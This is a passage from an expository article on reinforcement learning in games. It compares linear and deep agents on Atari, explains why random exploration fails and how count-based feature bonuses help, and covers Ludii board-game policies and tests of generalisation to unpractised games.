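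The linear agents' routines were simple, like the Brute's sequences, but firing while moving from side to side doesn't depend on exact timing, so an occasional delay does little harm. This may be one reason sticky actions lowered the linear agent's score by at most a fifth in these games. Sticky actions remove the benefit of memorising a whole game, but an agent can still do well with a crude routine.

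### Why random moves find so little

Most of these agents explored by occasionally taking a random action. Defazio and Graepel found this ineffective at 12 actions a second, because a single random action has little effect. In Space Invaders, for example, random moves very rarely carried the ship from one end of its range to the other, even though it can only move left and right.

In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface for air and then dive again. Defazio and Graepel's agents never did this through random exploration. Suppose surfacing takes ten upward moves in a row, and the agent currently prefers to stay down. Six of the 18 actions move the submarine up, so with 5% random actions, the chance of a random upward move is 1 in 60 at each decision, and the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁷. An agent that always acted at random would surface about once in 59,000 attempts.

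More randomness didn't solve the problem. A Sarsa agent playing Seaquest did well when it chose random actions at the usual rate of 5%. Rates below 2% gave poor results, while the agent still learned a reasonable policy at rates above 20%. Defazio and Graepel also tried repeating each random action for up to six steps. Two steps were sometimes better than one, but the difference was close to the noise level, and longer repeats mostly lowered the score. They suspect that random actions mainly kept the agents from getting stuck in useless loops, and that more of the exploration probably came from the noise caused by large weight changes.

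DQN chose its random actions in much the same way, so its deep network did little to prevent this problem. In the 2018 benchmark, Centipede was the only game where both agents' scores collapsed. The other collapses affected only one agent, so Machado and colleagues attribute most collapses to the algorithm. But both agents made little progress in Asteroids, Pitfall! and Tennis, which suggests that these games are themselves difficult.

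In Pitfall! and Tennis, random moves are more likely to bring a penalty than a reward, so an agent that learns correctly from this experience will learn to do nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a player may need thousands of actions to reach the first reward. DQN occasionally found a reward in Montezuma's Revenge but did not learn to find it consistently.

When both agents fail, poor exploration may not be the cause, because they could both lack something else. Machado and colleagues mention complicated dynamics, which require better features, as another possible cause. To separate these explanations, we need an experiment that changes how an agent explores but leaves its features the same.

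### A bonus for unfamiliar features

In *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, Martin and colleagues (2017) trained an agent using Sarsa(λ) and Blob-PROST, and gave it extra reward for reaching screens with unfamiliar features.

In a small problem, an agent can count its visits to each state and add a larger bonus for states it has rarely visited. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* explains that this doesn't work on Atari because the count stays at zero for almost every state, so all unvisited states look equally worth exploring. Martin and colleagues instead counted features, which recur even when whole screens don't.

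After t screens, the program estimates the probability of each feature's value as (n + ½)/(t + 1), where n is how often that value has occurred. It multiplies these probabilities to get the probability ρ of the whole screen. It then calculates ρ′, the probability the same screen would have after one more visit, and from the two it derives a pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

The bonus is β/√N, where β sets its size. Martin and colleagues illustrate the probabilities with an agent that has three binary features and has seen the combination (0, 1, 0) three times. With their setting of β = 0.05, the pseudo-counts and bonuses come out as follows:

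| Features | Times seen | ρ | ρ′ | Pseudo-count | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The pseudo-count for the familiar combination is close to the true count of 3. The agent has never seen the other two, but (1, 1, 0) gets a smaller bonus than (1, 0, 1) because it shares two values with the familiar combination, while (1, 0, 1) shares none.

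Martin and colleagues tested five games in which exploration is hard. They compared the agent with an otherwise identical one that explored only through random moves, and listed published scores for deep agents such as Double DQN:

| Game | Linear, random moves | Linear, with bonus | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 400 | 2,745 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,169 | 98 |
| Frostbite | 1,394 | 2,770 | 1,683 |
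| Q*bert | 3,895 | 4,112 | 15,088 |
| Freeway | 29.9 | 0 | 33 |

The linear agents trained for 100 million frames (80 million in Q*bert), while Double DQN trained for 200 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent without the bonus rarely left the first room and stopped improving after about 20 million frames. With the bonus, it visited up to 14 rooms and was still improving at the end of training.

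Since the features and the learning rule stayed the same, these gains must come from exploration or chance. The gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture are large and rest on five runs each. So a weighted sum of Blob-PROST features could represent a much better policy than Sarsa(λ) had found, and Sarsa(λ)'s old score of 400 in Montezuma's Revenge was low mostly because it explored poorly. Frostbite, Q*bert and Freeway had only two runs each, and the gain in Q*bert is too small to be much evidence of better exploration.

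In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With the bonus, the agent stood still and collected extra reward for watching new arrangements of traffic. Blob-PROST has many features that respond to traffic, and the bonus rewards novelty in all of them, whether or not they matter for crossing the road. The agent did better when Martin and colleagues reduced β from 0.05 to 0.035, but then they were no longer using the same setting for every game.

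*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) added a similar bonus to Double DQN, a deep agent, using a separate model to estimate how familiar each screen was. Martin and colleagues list this agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge as 3,459 after 100 million frames. The agent also had a modified learning target, which helped even without the bonus, so the bonus doesn't explain the whole rise from zero.

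Even so, better exploration made far more difference in Montezuma's Revenge than the choice between a linear and a deep agent. The choice of agent mattered more in Q*bert, where the bonus added about 200 points, while Double DQN scored almost four times as much as the linear agent without any bonus.

### Linear policies for hundreds of board games

Linear methods have a practical advantage when there are very many games. The Ludii system contains over 1,000 board games and puzzles for 1 to 16 players, according to *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025). Ludii turns a short description of each game's board, pieces and rules into a playable program. An agent can therefore use the rules to look ahead, as the programs for 2048 and Go did.

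Soemers, Piette and Browne (2019), in *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games*, trained linear policies to guide Monte Carlo tree search in Ludii. Each feature combines a small pattern with a move, such as placing a piece on an empty cell next to one of the player's own. The program describes positions by steps and turns from a starting cell, so the same feature can work on square and hexagonal boards.

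The policy gives each legal move a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s,a)), and learns by imitating the search it guides:

1. The program plays against itself, and the policy tells the search which moves to examine first.
2. After each move, the weights shift towards the choices that the search made. If the search tried a move 60% of the time and the policy gave it 20%, the weights on that move's features rise in proportion to the difference of 0.4.
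3. After each game, the program joins two existing features into a new one. It looks for a pair whose joint appearance goes with large errors in the policy.

The policy is linear, but the list of features grows during training. After 200 games of self-play, Soemers and colleagues tested the guided search against plain UCT, which chose moves at random in its simulated games. Both had 5 seconds per move. Among ten game variants, the guided search was clearly better in five, including Othello and Hex on the standard board, and slightly better in three. It made no visible difference in Gomoku and was clearly worse in Yavalath.

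In Yavalath, a player wins by making a line of four pieces but loses by making a line of three first. Calculating the features cut the number of simulated games by a factor of eight, and Soemers and colleagues attribute the defeat to this slowdown. But when they wrote three features by hand to recognise immediate wins and losses, and gave them large weights, the program beat UCT in 93% of games despite running 30 times fewer simulations. The linear function was therefore adequate even with the slowdown, and the main problem was that training had not found the right features and weights.

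Much of the playing strength in these results came from search. Without it, the trained policies won about 40% of games against UCT in Breakthrough and Teeko, and almost none in the other eight variants. The policies were still useful for guiding the search because it could correct their mistakes.

Speed also affected the results. Soemers and colleagues later compared four ways of calculating the same features, with the same weights, in 30 two-player games. The slowest version won about 37% of its games against the other three, and the better of the two new versions won about 60%. A linear policy can lose much of its advantage if its features are calculated slowly.

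These experiments did not compare linear policies with networks. Soemers and colleagues expected networks to play better but to need too much computation for hundreds or thousands of games. The 2022 experiments allowed up to 24 hours of training per game. At that limit, training on 1,000 games would take one machine 2.7 years. The competition agents get far less time to prepare for each game, so Soemers and colleagues describe their task as a less strict form of general game-playing.

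Another reason to avoid networks, which researchers gave in 2019, is that a network usually needs one output for every move that could ever be legal. In shogi, that meant 11,259 outputs. A linear policy only calculates a score for each move that is legal now. But *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) later described a way to construct the network's inputs and outputs automatically. It connects Ludii to Polygames, a program for training game-playing networks, and arranges any board as a grid of rows and columns. The shogi grid is 12 by 9 because it includes the cells that hold each player's captured pieces.

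Nobody then has to design the inputs separately for each game, but in some games two different moves may share an output. The main remaining reasons to use linear policies are that they need little compute and that it is easy to see what they have learned.

### Deep agents that passed the human scores

On the standard Atari games, deep agents eventually overcame the difficulties that had stopped both kinds of agent in 2018. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. Its network represents a family of policies, from very exploratory ones to one that only maximizes the score. A separate mechanism chooses among them during training.

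Agent57 needed a great deal of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* lists its scores at two points in training, next to those of a later agent called MEME:

| Game | Agent57, 1 billion frames | Agent57, 90 billion | MEME, 200 million | MEME, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,778 | 763,477 | 861,781 | 769,804 |
| Asteroids | 2,423 | 105,058 | 217,587 | 364,492 |
| Q*bert | 3,807 | 437,607 | 96,190 | 238,454 |
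| Surround | −8.6 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Ninety billion frames is about 47 years of play at 60 frames a second. After 1 billion frames, Agent57 scored less in Asterix and Q*bert than the 2018 linear agent, which had scored 4,395 and 6,993 after 200 million, though the rules were different. MEME passed the linear agent by a wide margin with the same number of frames.

A better approximator clearly helped with some of the difficulties in Atari games. In Star Gunner, DQN and the linear agent both explored with random moves, but DQN scored about 35 times as much after 200 million frames. DQN's features apparently captured something about aiming that Blob-PROST's pairwise features could not.

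The Asteroids results are harder to interpret. DQN used a deep network and still failed there, so depth alone was not enough. Later agents differed from DQN in exploration, training and other parts of the design all at once, so their scores don't show which change mattered most.

The linear agent's gains with an exploration bonus show that exploration was the main obstacle in Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. Pitfall! was even harder, and by 2018 only agents that had learned partly from demonstrations had succeeded at it. Agent57 later beat the human score without demonstrations, but the game remains difficult for agents with less training. In 2026, Lintunen and Machado's Wayfarer did not score above zero on it.

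Memory may matter in games with many rooms. DQN's four input screens and Blob-PROST's two cover well under a second of play, so the input has no record of what the agent saw in the previous room. Yet Martin and colleagues' linear agent reached up to 14 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge with no more memory than these. None of these comparisons tested the effect of adding memory alone, so we can't say how much it would have helped.

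Planning can make up for a weak policy, as it did in Ludii, but it isn't always necessary. In Asterix, search with the emulator scored hundreds of times as much as the best linear learner. Agent57 and MEME later scored more than twice as much as that search, without planning.

An agent that has no emulator to search with must learn a model of the game, and small errors in the model can spoil a plan. Machado and colleagues show an early model of Freeway that predicted the traffic well until the chicken reached the other side, the only event that brings a reward. The model then failed to add the point or return the chicken to the start, and later some of the cars disappeared from its predictions.

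DeepMind's MuZero later planned successfully with a learned model. As Soemers, Mella and colleagues point out, MuZero could use the same input and output format for all 57 Atari games because they share a screen and a joystick. For Go, chess and shogi, people still had to choose the format for each game, and MuZero needed a working copy of the game to train on.

### Games an agent has not practised

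Agent57 and MEME beat the human score in 57 games, but they learned each game separately. Their scores measure how well a method learns with plenty of practice, not whether an agent can play a new game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, by Delfosse and colleagues, shows that even small changes to a familiar game can cause agents to fail. Many agents relied on shortcuts that stopped working when the rules changed, and agents could not always play a close copy of the game they had learned.

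The 2018 version of the ALE includes the extra modes and difficulty levels that many Atari games had on the original console. Researchers can train an agent on one version of Freeway and see how quickly it learns another. This tests whether skills carry over to a related game, which is easier than playing an entirely new one because the variants look alike and follow similar rules.

Language models make it possible to test an agent on games it has never practised. In *AtariBench*, one set of weights plays every game, as with Gato. The game pauses for each decision, so the model has to choose good actions but does not have to react quickly.

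The AI coding agents that wrote programs for 2048 had a task close to the one in general game-playing competitions, except that the agent produces a specialised player instead of playing the game itself. A linear evaluation may be a sensible part of such a program, since it is fast to run and an AI agent can now design its features.

People have written a lot about Atari games and 2048, so a language model's training data may include what a key does in Montezuma's Revenge, or that large tiles belong in a corner in 2048. Good results on these games would therefore not show that the model can figure out how to play an unfamiliar game.

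A stricter test would use games that nobody has written about. Ludii's predecessor could generate complete new board games, so researchers need not run out of them. Measuring performance would still take a lot of computation. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* notes that many Ludii games need a turn limit to guarantee that they end. The paper treats finding the best agent for each game as an exploration problem, in which researchers have to decide which agents to test next.
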